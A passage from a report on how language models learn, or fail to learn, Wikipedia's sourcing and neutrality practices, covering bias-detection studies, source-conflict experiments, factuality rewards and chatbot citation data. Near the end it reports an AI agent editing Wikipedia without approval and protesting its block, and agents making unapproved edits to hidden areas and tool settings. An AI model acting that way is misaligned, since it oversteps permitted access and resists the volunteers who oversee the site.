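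Methods for tracing a model's answers back to its training data don't recover the missing process either. In *Redefining Value*, Yin considers using influence scores to identify which Wikipedia pages or contributors matter most. These scores estimate how much each training text contributes to a model's performance, but Yin points out that they can't explain the collaboration that made those pages reliable.

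### Detecting and repairing biased sentences

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether models can apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The researchers used sentences that Wikipedia editors had changed for neutrality between 2004 and 2019, each paired with the editor's replacement. They showed three models 300 single sentences and asked which were neutral. Half were biased and half repaired, so guessing would get 50 percent right. Some prompts left neutrality undefined, some quoted Wikipedia's policy, and some also gave ten labelled examples.

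| Model | No definition | Policy text | Policy text and ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 53% | 55% |
| Mistral-Medium | 57% | 60% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 63% | 59% |

The first column comes closest to measuring what the models had absorbed in training, and its scores are barely better than chance. Quoting the policy made no significant difference to any model, so the errors did not come mainly from ignorance of the rule's wording. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called too many sentences biased (83 percent), while Mistral-Medium called too many neutral.

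The models seemed to rely on emotive words. They easily caught a sentence that praised a novel's "excellent characterization", but they also flagged one reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4's explanation was that this sentence stated an opinion as a fact, even though it only reported the insult and properly attributed it to the advertisement.

The test was hard, though, because each label reflects one editor's decision and the models saw the sentence without the rest of the article. In earlier research, people found the biased word in such sentences only 37 percent of the time. The collection also covers only biased wording, so it can't be used to test whether a model would give each view its due weight, which requires knowing what the sources say.

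Ashkinaze and colleagues then had GPT-4 repair 200 biased sentences under four sets of instructions. They compared the words it removed with the words the editors had removed:

recall = words both removed ÷ words the editor removed

precision = words both removed ÷ words GPT-4 removed

On average, GPT-4 removed 79 percent of the words that editors had removed (recall), but only 37 percent of the words it removed were ones that editors had also removed (precision). It changed about 14 words per sentence, not counting common ones such as "the", while editors changed about four. Editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 mostly added them. Telling it to change only what was necessary raised precision to 47 percent at best, but recall then fell to 67 percent.

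In a blind comparison, 147 Americans recruited online judged GPT-4's version more neutral than the editor's about 70 percent of the time, and usually more fluent too. Their preference was sometimes justified. When an article stated that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, the editor changed this to "treats", which is a stronger claim, while one of GPT-4's versions read "claims to treat". But in another case, GPT-4 replaced "noted", describing a photographer, with a longer phrase that was just as flattering.

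These results are dated, since OpenAI and Mistral have replaced all three models several times and nobody seems to have published a repeat on current ones. Later evidence is less direct. Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that text from language models often broke the policies on neutrality, verifiability and original research, and that they checked and rewrote it heavily before using it. Their complaints cover the sourcing rules, which Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test, but interviews can't show how often the models fail.

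Models can detect breaches of neutrality much better when researchers fine-tune them on records of editors' decisions. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) reports that such models have generally performed well. The records come from the edit histories that ordinary training copies leave out. This suggests that corrections can help a model learn something about the rule that it doesn't learn from finished articles. The paper also warns against using these detectors to compare Wikipedia with other publications, because they may react to differences in style rather than in fairness. Even the specialised models may therefore have learned mostly Wikipedia's style.

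### What a model learns when its training texts conflict

A sourcing standard could also affect which claims a model learns. If models learned more from careful sources than from careless ones, training would apply a rough version of Wikipedia's sourcing rules.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether a text's style affects which facts a model favors. For each of 1,000 invented people, they wrote two sets of biographies in different styles, and each set gave a different birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters on both sets equally. They counted how often the model gave a plain statement of the facts from one style a higher probability than a plain statement of the facts from the other.

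| Preferred style | Other style | Preferred version more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |

The models favored neither newspaper nor scientific style over the other. Their preference for formal text held when the researchers phrased the test statements like a novel, and two Chinese models showed it in Chinese. In the Pythia family, the preference grew with model size. Nobody tested an encyclopedic style, but that style is closer to a newspaper's than to a novel's, so Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and Grokipedia would probably all benefit from the preference.

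The preference is modest and depends on agreement with other texts. Li, Cao and colleagues added more biographies, in a plain style, for some of the people. When these agreed with the novel-style version nine times as often as with the newspaper version, the model came to favour the novel style for the other people as well. When the extra biographies were evenly split, the preference disappeared. This suggests that models favour claims made in a formal tone because formal texts have tended to agree with the rest of the training data.

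Trusting texts because they are formal and consistent is sensible where most texts are independent of each other, but it is a poor habit where a government has scripted the newspapers, since scripted newspapers are also formal and consistent. Wikipedia's editors can at least ask whether newspapers that agree all relied on the same source.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that models can learn to favour a source from its record of accuracy alone. They gave famous people meaningless code names and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a random tag standing for a source and "xyz" is the code name. The model also trained on questions and answers about the code names. The answers always matched the definitions under one tag and never those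 under the other. In a second round of training, the model saw new definitions under both tags, but no questions about them. Tests then showed that it had absorbed more of the new definitions under the tag whose earlier definitions had matched the answers.

Nobody had told the model which tag to trust, so training on enough text might in principle teach it that Wikipedia is a better guide than an anonymous forum. But the effect was small. On a more direct test, the model did better with definitions under a tag it had never seen than with those under the reliable tag, which is hard to explain. "Reliable" also meant only that a source helped predict other training text, so an encyclopedia that much of the web copies would count as reliable even if it was wrong.

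Word order mattered in both experiments. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw little or no effect when the tag came after the person's name. When Li, Cao and colleagues put the name of an invented newspaper at the end of a biography instead of the start, the model's internal activity no longer separated reliable newspapers from unreliable ones. Wikipedia puts its footnotes after the claims they support, so a model might learn those claims much as before even if developers restored the references to their training copies.

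Developers can easily put a text's source before the text, and some have tried it for other reasons. Labelling texts with their web domains helps models store more knowledge. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that domain names such as en.wikipedia.org worked about as well as full addresses, while address suffixes alone did much worse. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that a model's predictions improved faster when web addresses preceded the text. Both results could occur even if the model didn't distinguish more trustworthy sites from less trustworthy ones. The first paper suggests that labels may help simply by grouping related documents.

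*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives every training document an identifier and teaches the model to answer a question with both the answer and the identifier of a document that supports it. The researchers test the model on documents that were not used in the question-answering training. This comes nearer to Wikipedia's citation requirement, but the model would cite a hoax as readily as a reliable source unless it had also learned to judge sources.

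Consistency can protect an error as well as a truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and measured

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)).

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59 percent, so it favoured correct answers. When all the errors for a type of problem followed a single false rule, models of every size stayed at or slightly below 50 percent. The exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a solution. Models favoured the correct answers over that one, so consistent errors aren't always as persuasive as the truth. Mathematics is an unusual case, since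 right answers follow from rules a model can learn. Still, the result suggests that scattered vandalism in an encyclopedia may do less harm than a consistent slant like the one Croatian Wikipedia had.

### Judging sources while reading

Many of the same questions arise when a model reads documents to answer a question. In these experiments, the model's task is closer to an editor's, because it is given the conflicting sources.

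An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), found little sign that models judge sources by Wikipedia's standards. The researchers gave a model two web pages that took opposite sides on a question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which side its answer took. Adding scientific references to a page, or making its tone more neutral, had no effect or slightly reduced the chance that the model would side with it. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised that chance considerably. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, and the researchers left out the pages' addresses, so the models could not use a site's reputation.

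*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave language models texts along with their source addresses. The texts described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, and GPT-4o wrote them in the style of *Britannica*, *The New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan fiction site. Every prompt warned the model being tested to ignore untrustworthy sources. In one task, the model had to choose between conflicting figures in a Reddit post and a Wikipedia article. In another, the post and the article each contained a fact that the other lacked, and the model had to write a factual summary.

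| Model | Failed to give Wikipedia's figure | Put Reddit material in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 67.3% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 72.8% |
| o3 | 3.5% | 70.0% |

OpenAI's reasoning models, o4-mini and o3, nearly always chose Wikipedia's figure over Reddit's. But when nothing contradicted Reddit, they used it about as often as GPT-4o did. When the only relevant document was a 4chan post, o3 repeated its answer 99 percent of the time, despite instructions to say "I don't know". Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, leave out a claim supported only by a forum post, whether or not anyone disputes it.

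The models could tell good sources from bad ones when asked. Gemini's reasoning on one summary included a note that fan fiction was not a factual source and needed caution, but Gemini still wrote that the agency might run a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman trace this weakness to pretraining, in which a model is trained on many unlabelled documents, and several on the same subject rarely appear together. Reasoning helped with contradictions, so newer models may do better at the summaries too, but that needs testing.

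*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) comes closest to testing how models handle a dispute that no encyclopedia has covered. The researchers gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair differed in one equally plausible detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers then named a source for each table and measured how much this changed the probability of an answer. Naming the sources shifted the models' answers toward government agencies over newspapers, and toward newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

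This ranking leaves out a question that Wikipedia's editors ask, which is whether a source is independent of the matter in dispute. A civil registry is a good source for a date of birth, and the editors might well accept it. But a model that applied the same ranking to Kelmar Bridge would believe the army because it belongs to the government.

The models favoured the government's table over a social media user's, but switched to the user's table when it appeared twice. Their average preference moved by about 30 points. Naming two users above a single copy of the table moved it by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's. Under Wikipedia's due-weight rule, including the same source twice would add no weight. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training of one small model reduced the effect by up to 79 percent.

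Schuster and colleagues also repeated the main test with a third option, "Can't be answered", which would be the best choice when two equally plausible tables are both unsourced. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters gave this option 59 percent of the probability, but the three OLMo 2 models gave it about 1 percent or less. Encyclopedic text made up a sizeable part of OLMo 2's mid-training, so training on such text evidently wasn't enough on its own to teach those models to decline to answer. However, the tests didn't let models report both versions with their sources or reason before answering. A free written answer might have been more careful.

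Labels have little effect on some newer systems too. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) examines agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, was told to consider the labels, but it accepted 67.5 percent of search results labeled Wikipedia and 64.7 percent of those labeled X. Explicit reliability ratings had slightly more effect, with 68.4 percent accepted for "High" and 63.6 percent for "Low". Other experiments found stronger preferences, but these didn't show that models were checking sources either. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that a source's name sometimes completely overrode its content, and that simple instructions often failed to correct this.

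### Wikipedia as the answer key

Developers can also pass on an encyclopedia's standard through the tests they use and the behaviour they reward. The best-known example is FActScore, a measure from 2023. A program splits a model's biography of someone into short claims and checks each one, in the usual version, against Wikipedia:

FActScore = claims that Wikipedia supports ÷ all claims in the answer.

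The measure counts agreement with Wikipedia as truth, which is reasonable for most birth dates but gives odd results for disputed events. If an editor has shortened the Kelmar Bridge article to "Soldiers fired first," a model gets credit for writing the same thing but may lose credit for writing "Survivors say that soldiers fired first," because the article no longer mentions survivors. The score also covers only the claims an answer makes, so leaving out the army's denial does not lower it. A model can therefore get a perfect score with an answer that Wikipedia's own editors would reject as one-sided.

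The effect is stronger when developers turn such a score into a reward, because training then pushes the model towards whatever the score favours. The main reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) is

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB,

where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* is the number that a checker finds supported. *B* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the model before this training, and otherwise 0. The constants λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten gets 0.82 for the first term, and one with 18 out of 20 gets 0.86. The longer answer also earns more for detail, although it contains twice as many unsupported claims. No part of the formula rewards attribution or a fair account of both sides.

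*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that rewards of this kind can go wrong in practice. One reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which appeared in about two-fifths of long answers. Another looked up Wikipedia pages by title, so it gave no useful signal about factuality when the prompt was a question, which has no title to look up.

Current methods rely less on Wikipedia alone. VeriScore, which checks claims for the reward described above, compares them with web search results. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as a baseline, along with an all-or-nothing reward that penalises an answer for any inconsistency with retrieved documents. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces live checking with checklists that developers prepare before training, which made scoring more than three times as fast as FActScore.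 Other tests, including *The FACTS Leaderboard*, still use Wikipedia.

Replacing Wikipedia with the open web removes Wikipedia's errors, but also its editors' judgment about sources. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, treats every document as equally reliable, so a conspiracy site can count as conflicting with a reference work. The paper acknowledges this and reports a small trial in which a model rated the documents' trustworthiness before revising its answers. The model's score on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

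A few tests are designed to measure whether models follow Wikipedia's editorial standards. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) grades research agents by the criteria Wikipedia's editors use for a "Good Article". An agent has to cite reliable sources within the text, add no original research and give each viewpoint its due weight. The test can't apply the criterion that an article be stable and free of edit wars, because no other editors challenge what the agent writes. Even so, training a model to do well on such a test would teach it much more of Wikipedia's practice than training it to do well on FActScore would.

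### An encyclopedic tone without the checking

Models may pick up the tone of an encyclopedia more readily than the practice behind it. Every sentence they train on carries the tone, but the training copy leaves out the pages and books where the checking happened. Most readers thought GPT-4's rewrites sounded more neutral than the editors', though GPT-4 could barely distinguish biased sentences from repaired ones. Gemini identified fan fiction but used it anyway. Grokipedia's articles also read like an encyclopedia's, but their slant varies with the subject.

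The evidence is weaker on whether tone also affects how readily a model treats a text's claims as fact. Invented facts written in a formal style had an advantage of roughly 60 to 40 in training, which other texts could reverse. Slocum and colleagues found that false claims took hold somewhat less well on some tests after they replaced technical language in their documents with everyday wording, but the change also made the documents more generic. Wan and colleagues found no benefit from a neutral tone when models read web pages. Tone probably affects the people who read a model's answers more than it affects the model.

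Models may be able to learn the practice. Reasoning models were far better at resolving contradictions, and detectors trained on editors' corrections did well. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes talk pages and complete edit histories as well as articles, so a developer could train one model on the articles alone and another on all three. If the second model scored higher on *R* for disputes that neither had seen, it would have learned the volunteers' rules as well as their text.

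## Whether looking sources up replaces what was learned in training

A model that never learned how Wikipedia's editors weigh sources can still benefit from their work if it reads the current article before it answers. Most of the big chatbots can now search the web, but they do so for a minority of questions and don't always follow the pages they open. If they always searched and followed what they found, the distorted Croatian article on Jasenovac would do little harm today, because they would read the repaired version.

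### When a chatbot searches, and what it reads

The model first decides whether a question needs a search. If so, it writes a query and sends it to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of pages with short extracts. The model opens some of those pages, or uses only the extracts, and writes an answer with links. Apart from the ranking, every step depends on what the model learned in training.

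Profound, a marketing firm that sells tools for tracking what chatbots cite, studied English-language ChatGPT conversations in the United States from October to December 2025. Only about 18 percent triggered at least one search. ChatGPT cited sources in reply to 12.6 percent of opening messages, 4.5 percent of tenth messages and 3 percent of twentieth messages. Someone who asks about Kelmar Bridge late in a long chat will therefore probably get an answer based on what the model learned in training.

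Chatbot companies don't fully disclose which search engines their products use. Peec AI, another marketing firm, believes that ChatGPT relies heavily on Google. Ray, in *Are Citations in AI Search Affected by Google Organic Visibility Changes?*, agrees that the evidence for this is growing but notes that OpenAI has never confirmed it. She adds that people in the industry believe Perplexity uses its own crawler and the search service of Brave, a browser company.

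Even if ChatGPT uses Google, it seems to choose quite different pages. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 questions to several systems and listed the 100 websites each cited most. They measured overlap as the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on either. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, had a 68 percent overlap with Google's ordinary results, which works out at about 81 shared sites. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with search had a 25 percent overlap with those results, or 40 shared sites. It cited encyclopedias and news agencies much more than Google did, and social media hardly at all.

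A link also doesn't prove that the answer came from the linked page. A 2023 audit cited by Huang and colleagues found that links fully supported only 51.5 percent of the statements in AI search answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on news questions and told them to cite their sources. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8 percent of its answers and got 85 percent right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them less often, in 84.7 percent, but got 93.7 percent right.

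### When a page contradicts the model

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) sets out several kinds of conflict that researchers distinguish. A page the model looks up can contradict what it learned in training, the pages can contradict each other, or what the model learned can itself be inconsistent, so that its answer changes with the wording of the question. All of these could happen at once with Kelmar Bridge.

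In the simplest case, a model given a page that contradicts its training often repeats what the page says, even when the page is wrong. For *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou of Stanford University altered the answers in documents about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. Models that could answer correctly without the document gave the altered answer more than 60 percent of the time. They did so less often when the alteration was wildly implausible, and more often when they had been less confident in their original answer. Those models are now old, but in the later tests of state media, one government's articles also moved models' answers towards that government's territorial claims.

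Disputed facts seem to be more stubborn. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, describes experiments that compared stable facts with ones that change over time or that people dispute. To find out how settled a fact was inside the model, the researchers sampled many answers to one question, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the semantic entropy:

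H = −Σ *p*(*g*) log *p*(*g*),

where *p*(*g*) is the share of answers in group *g*. A model that always blames the soldiers scores 0. One that blames each side half the time scores log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers then supplied a text that contradicted the model and measured how far its answers moved. The more changeable or disputed the fact, the less the text persuaded the model, and this predicted the outcome better than the fact's popularity did.

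That is hard to reconcile with *ClashEval*, where models with low confidence changed their answers more easily. Low confidence can have two causes, which may explain the difference. The training data may have contained almost nothing about a subject, so any page can change the answer, or a great deal of conflicting material, so one more page changes little. If so, lookup should work well for the population of a small town and rather badly for a massacre that two countries have argued about for decades. That would be unfortunate, because Wikipedia's editors do their most careful work on contested articles, and old copies of those articles are the most likely to mislead.

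Engineers have looked for a simple way to make a model rely on the text it is given over what it learned in training. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, appeared to favour the supplied text, and others the model's memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* reports earlier work in which heads swapped roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly, so adjusting one head may not reliably steer the model either way. The same conflict affects the tests that developers rely on. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines models that grade answers against a reference and make errors when the reference contradicts what they learned in training.

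### Search and plain statements

Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini hedged less when it used search. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5 percent of its answers without search and 1.5 percent with it. They made up 1 percent of Google's AI Overviews.

They describe search as removing hedges while preserving the language of confidence, but their figures show a smaller contrast. Words such as "always" and "definitely" also fell, from 1 percent of the text to 0.7 percent with search and 0.5 percent in the overviews. Confident words declined somewhat less than hedges did, so the ratio of confident words to hedges rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

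Using fewer hedges may be fair, since a model that has found a birth date on three websites has no reason to write "probably". Huang and colleagues didn't check whether each summary hedged less than the pages behind it, and most of their questions have uncontroversial answers. Still, with fewer hedges, more claims may reach users as settled fact, even when a sentence ends with a link to its source. Someone who reads "Soldiers fired first" and doesn't click the small encyclopedia link after it still sees a plain statement.

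### How often chatbots cite Wikipedia

Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Mostly Source Wikipedia; Google AI Overviews Mostly Source Reddit* (June 2025) listed Wikipedia as ChatGPT's top source "for answers" at 47.9 percent, the figure people repeat most often. This wording sounds as though almost half of all answers came from Wikipedia.

The number comes from Profound (2025), whose page on citation patterns gives two measures. Wikipedia received 7.8 percent of all the citations that the firm recorded for ChatGPT between August 2024 and June 2025. The ten most-cited sites together received 16.3 percent, and

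7.8 ÷ 16.3 = 47.9 percent.

So the famous figure is Wikipedia's share of citations to ten websites, not its share of answers. It excludes the other 84 percent of citations.

| What the figure counts | Period | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations to ChatGPT's ten most-cited sites | August 2024 to June 2025 | 47.9% |
| Share of all ChatGPT citations | August 2024 to June 2025 | 7.8% |
| Share of all ChatGPT citations | October to December 2025 | 5% |
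| Share of ChatGPT conversations with citations that cite it | October to December 2025 | 18% |

If 18 percent of ChatGPT conversations involve a search and 18 percent of those with citations cite Wikipedia, then only about 3 percent of all conversations cite Wikipedia. The model's training on Wikipedia can affect any of the rest.

These counts come from a marketing firm and are best treated as leads to check. ChatGPT's top ten in the earlier data includes the software review site G2, NerdWallet and TechRadar, which suggests that many of the questions were about what to buy. 5W (2026), a public relations firm, combined nine published studies but concedes that they count different things and that it verified none of them.

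Academic counts of chatbot citations don't agree either. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which ran 651 queries between June and September 2026, ChatGPT cited 2 pages per answer and Gemini 10.1, while Perplexity cited nothing in 96 percent of its answers. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found 14.7 sources per answer for ChatGPT, 7.9 for Perplexity and 7.3 for Gemini. The first study evidently asked about products and services, because 64 percent of ChatGPT's links went to the providers' own websites. The choice of questions and the way researchers access each chatbot can apparently reverse the ranking.

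For encyclopedic questions, Wikipedia's share is far higher. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini with search cited it for 49 percent of questions, ranging from 35 percent in business to 74 percent in music. Google's AI Overviews cited it for 28 percent, and it appeared on the first page of Google's ordinary results for 81 percent. But the questions came from Natural Questions, a set of searches from around 2018 that Google's researchers had limited to those with a Wikipedia page near the top of the results, so the 49 percent is close to a best case for Wikipedia. In Profound's data, which leans toward commercial topics, Wikipedia receives 0.6 percent of citations in AI Overviews, well behind Reddit, YouTube and Quora.

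*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) also found that Wikipedia was among the most-cited sites for most of the four assistants it tested on the kind of claims fact-checkers handle. Wikipedia seems to be one of the sites chatbots cite most, and is usually the one ChatGPT cites most. Its share of citations varies by question and company.

How often ChatGPT cites Wikipedia also changes over time. Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, recorded a sharp fall in ChatGPT's citations of Wikipedia and Reddit in mid-September 2025. Its head of organic and AI visibility, Sergei Rogulin, suspected that OpenAI was trying not to rely too heavily on particular sites. If he is right, a change at OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's citations of Wikipedia within days, without any change to Wikipedia itself.

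An answer can cite a page without drawing on it, so Huang and colleagues also measured how much of each answer its sources supported. They split answers into single claims, estimated the probability that each cited page implied each claim, and compared each page's average with the average for all pages cited in the same answer. Wikipedia scored 2.6 percentage points above average for GPT-4o mini and 5.4 points above for AI Overviews.

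Some of that advantage may come from the method, which credits a page for its best-matching passage. Long pages have more passages that could match, and Wikipedia's articles tend to be long. When the researchers averaged over passages instead, most of the general advantage of long pages disappeared, but they don't report how this changed Wikipedia's score. A claim could also match Wikipedia because the model had learned it from Wikipedia years earlier, in which case the cited page agrees with the claim but wasn't its source.

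### Grokipedia in other companies' chatbots

In early 2026 *The Guardian* found ChatGPT citing Grokipedia, Elon Musk's encyclopedia. According to Tech Digest, a Nigerian technology site, the newspaper asked more than a dozen questions and got nine Grokipedia citations. These appeared in answers on fairly obscure subjects, not on heavily documented ones such as the attack on the US Capitol. One answer repeated a claim about the historian Richard Evans that *The Guardian* had already debunked. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* names the model as GPT-5.2 and adds that Grokipedia content had also turned up in answers from Anthropic's Claude. The Verge, as quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, found citations in Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews and in Perplexity's and Microsoft's products, though it called Grokipedia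 a minor source overall.

OpenAI replied that it aims to draw on "a broad range of publicly available sources". That is a defensible policy for a search product, and Grokipedia does have good articles, but the policy doesn't solve the problem of poor sources on obscure subjects. There may be only two or three pages on such a subject, so there is little to offset a poor one, and the model probably learned too little about the subject in training to correct the page's errors.

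Law's *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (2026) gives the best side-by-side count of AI citations to the two encyclopedias, using data from his employer, the marketing company Ahrefs. As of March 2026, Ahrefs had recorded 24.9 million citations for Wikipedia and 356,200 for Grokipedia, a ratio of 70 to one. Wikipedia's estimated search traffic was 1,615 times Grokipedia's, so chatbots cited Grokipedia much more than its human readership would suggest. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode accounted for most of those citations.

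ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews all began recommending Grokipedia less in late January or early February, as it slipped in Google's rankings, according to Malte Landwehr of Peec AI, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) reported further falls in April, and an August update said they were continuing. Search Engine Roundtable's analyst compares this to other sites that publish machine-written pages in bulk, rise quickly in Google and then collapse.

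The timing doesn't prove that Google's demotion caused the fall in ChatGPT, since OpenAI could have acted on its own after the bad publicity. The link is more direct for Google's own products, because they draw on the same rankings. Either way, a company that neither writes an encyclopedia nor trains a chatbot may be able to reduce the encyclopedia's influence on the chatbot's answers, for reasons unrelated to any particular article.

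### What an edit can do now

Before chatbots could search, an edit could change their answers only through a later round of training. With search, an edit to the Kelmar Bridge article can change an answer within hours, or as soon as the chatbot opens the live page. If the chatbot reads a search engine's stored copy, it won't see the edit until the search engine crawls the page again.

A reversal reaches answers based on lookup just as fast. If someone deletes the army's denial at noon and another volunteer restores it at three, people who ask in between may get an answer without the denial, and people who ask at four should get both accounts. A model trained on a copy made at one o'clock could still leave out the denial whenever it answered without searching. Lookup therefore corrects an answer only when the question triggers a search, and the same company can give both versions on the same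 afternoon.

This makes the current text more valuable to people with something to sell or hide. Profound advises its clients to practise "Wikipedia hygiene", by which it means keeping key pages accurate and well sourced. A company that follows this advice honestly improves Wikipedia, but a less honest one has a motive to trim its article just before a product launch. The volunteers who watch pages therefore become more important, as does the public record of their work, which *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026) recommends to journalists as a source of leads.

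Fast correction also requires someone who can correct the source. Grok left readers' suggestions unreviewed for five months in 2026, and during that time a chatbot could keep citing a Grokipedia error that several people had already reported.

A publisher can try to let chatbots look up and quote its current pages while refusing to let models train on them. According to PPC Land, Grokipedia's robots.txt, for example, defines "ai-input", which includes live lookup, separately from "ai-train".

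### Models that read what models wrote

Other companies' chatbots now retrieve Grokipedia articles written by Grok, and people paste the chatbots' answers into web pages that developers will collect for the next round of training. A single mistake by Grok can then appear in the training data on several pages that seem to agree, and models tend to give weight to repetition.

English Wikipedia's editors have tried to keep their site out of the loop in which models learn from model-written text. On 20 March 2026, according to Particle News, they adopted a policy that bans using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with narrow exceptions for copyediting one's own writing and for translation. The translation exception carries some risk, given what translation software did to Greenlandic Wikipedia, though far more people can check English text.

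In one early case, an AI agent named Tom edited under the name TomWikiAssist. Volunteers noticed that its entries looked machine-written and blocked the account as an unapproved bot. Tom then published posts protesting the block. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, thought the block was an overreaction, but admitted that he "might have suggested" the subject of the posts. Gizmodo took this as a sign that the protest was less spontaneous than it looked.

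The ban covers one language edition and works only when somebody recognises the text. Editors can block a clumsy bot, but a person who pastes in a well-edited chatbot paragraph will often escape notice. Automated editing is a separate worry. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed that OpenAI's agents had made unapproved edits. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) places these edits in test areas that general readers don't see and in the settings of a citation tool. According to *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026), the Foundation warned that agents might one day make "misleading edits at scale", which volunteers would have to find and undo.

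There may be fewer volunteers to do it. The Foundation has said that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8 percent in 2025, after it identified bots posing as people. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center followed nearly 70,000 Google searches by 900 American adults. They clicked an ordinary result 8 percent of the time when Google showed an AI summary and 15 percent when it didn't, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. They followed a link inside the summary on only 1 percent of visits. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need only a short answer, which may explain part of the gap. Gildersleve argues more broadly that AI tools are eroding both Wikipedia's content and its audience.

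Wikipedia still had more than 3.5 billion visits in August 2026, according to Mantzarlis, but Dash's worry about recruiting editors remains. China's block of Wikipedia in 2005 discouraged even contributors outside the mainland. However, that block removed a large audience suddenly, and a slow decline might have a weaker effect or none. If editors do become scarcer, chatbots will draw on articles that fewer people check, while mistakes in those articles reach users faster.

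### What the paid agreements cover

AI companies can copy Wikipedia for free, but heavy crawling strains its servers. The Wikimedia Foundation therefore sells Wikimedia Enterprise, a service that delivers the content in bulk. In January 2026, on Wikipedia's 25th birthday, the Foundation announced Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners. *AI Giants Share Wikipedia’s Costs* describes the deal as financial support in return for easier access to training data.

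The money helps pay for the site, and a reliable supply of current articles should help corrections reach the companies sooner. In a presentation on bot traffic, the Wikimedia Foundation also asks companies that reuse its content to follow its rules on automated access and to give consistent attribution that brings readers back. It has also asked AI developers to credit the human contributors, according to Tech Digest.

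None of this gives editors a say in how a company uses their work. The Foundation signs the contracts, and neither it nor its partners appear to have announced any term that would let volunteers object if a developer stripped out attributions, repeated some articles more than others or quoted an article's first sentence without the second. The Foundation would have little leverage to demand such a term, because Wikipedia's licence already lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, if they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. Lawyers still disagree about whether a trained model or its answers count as adaptations.
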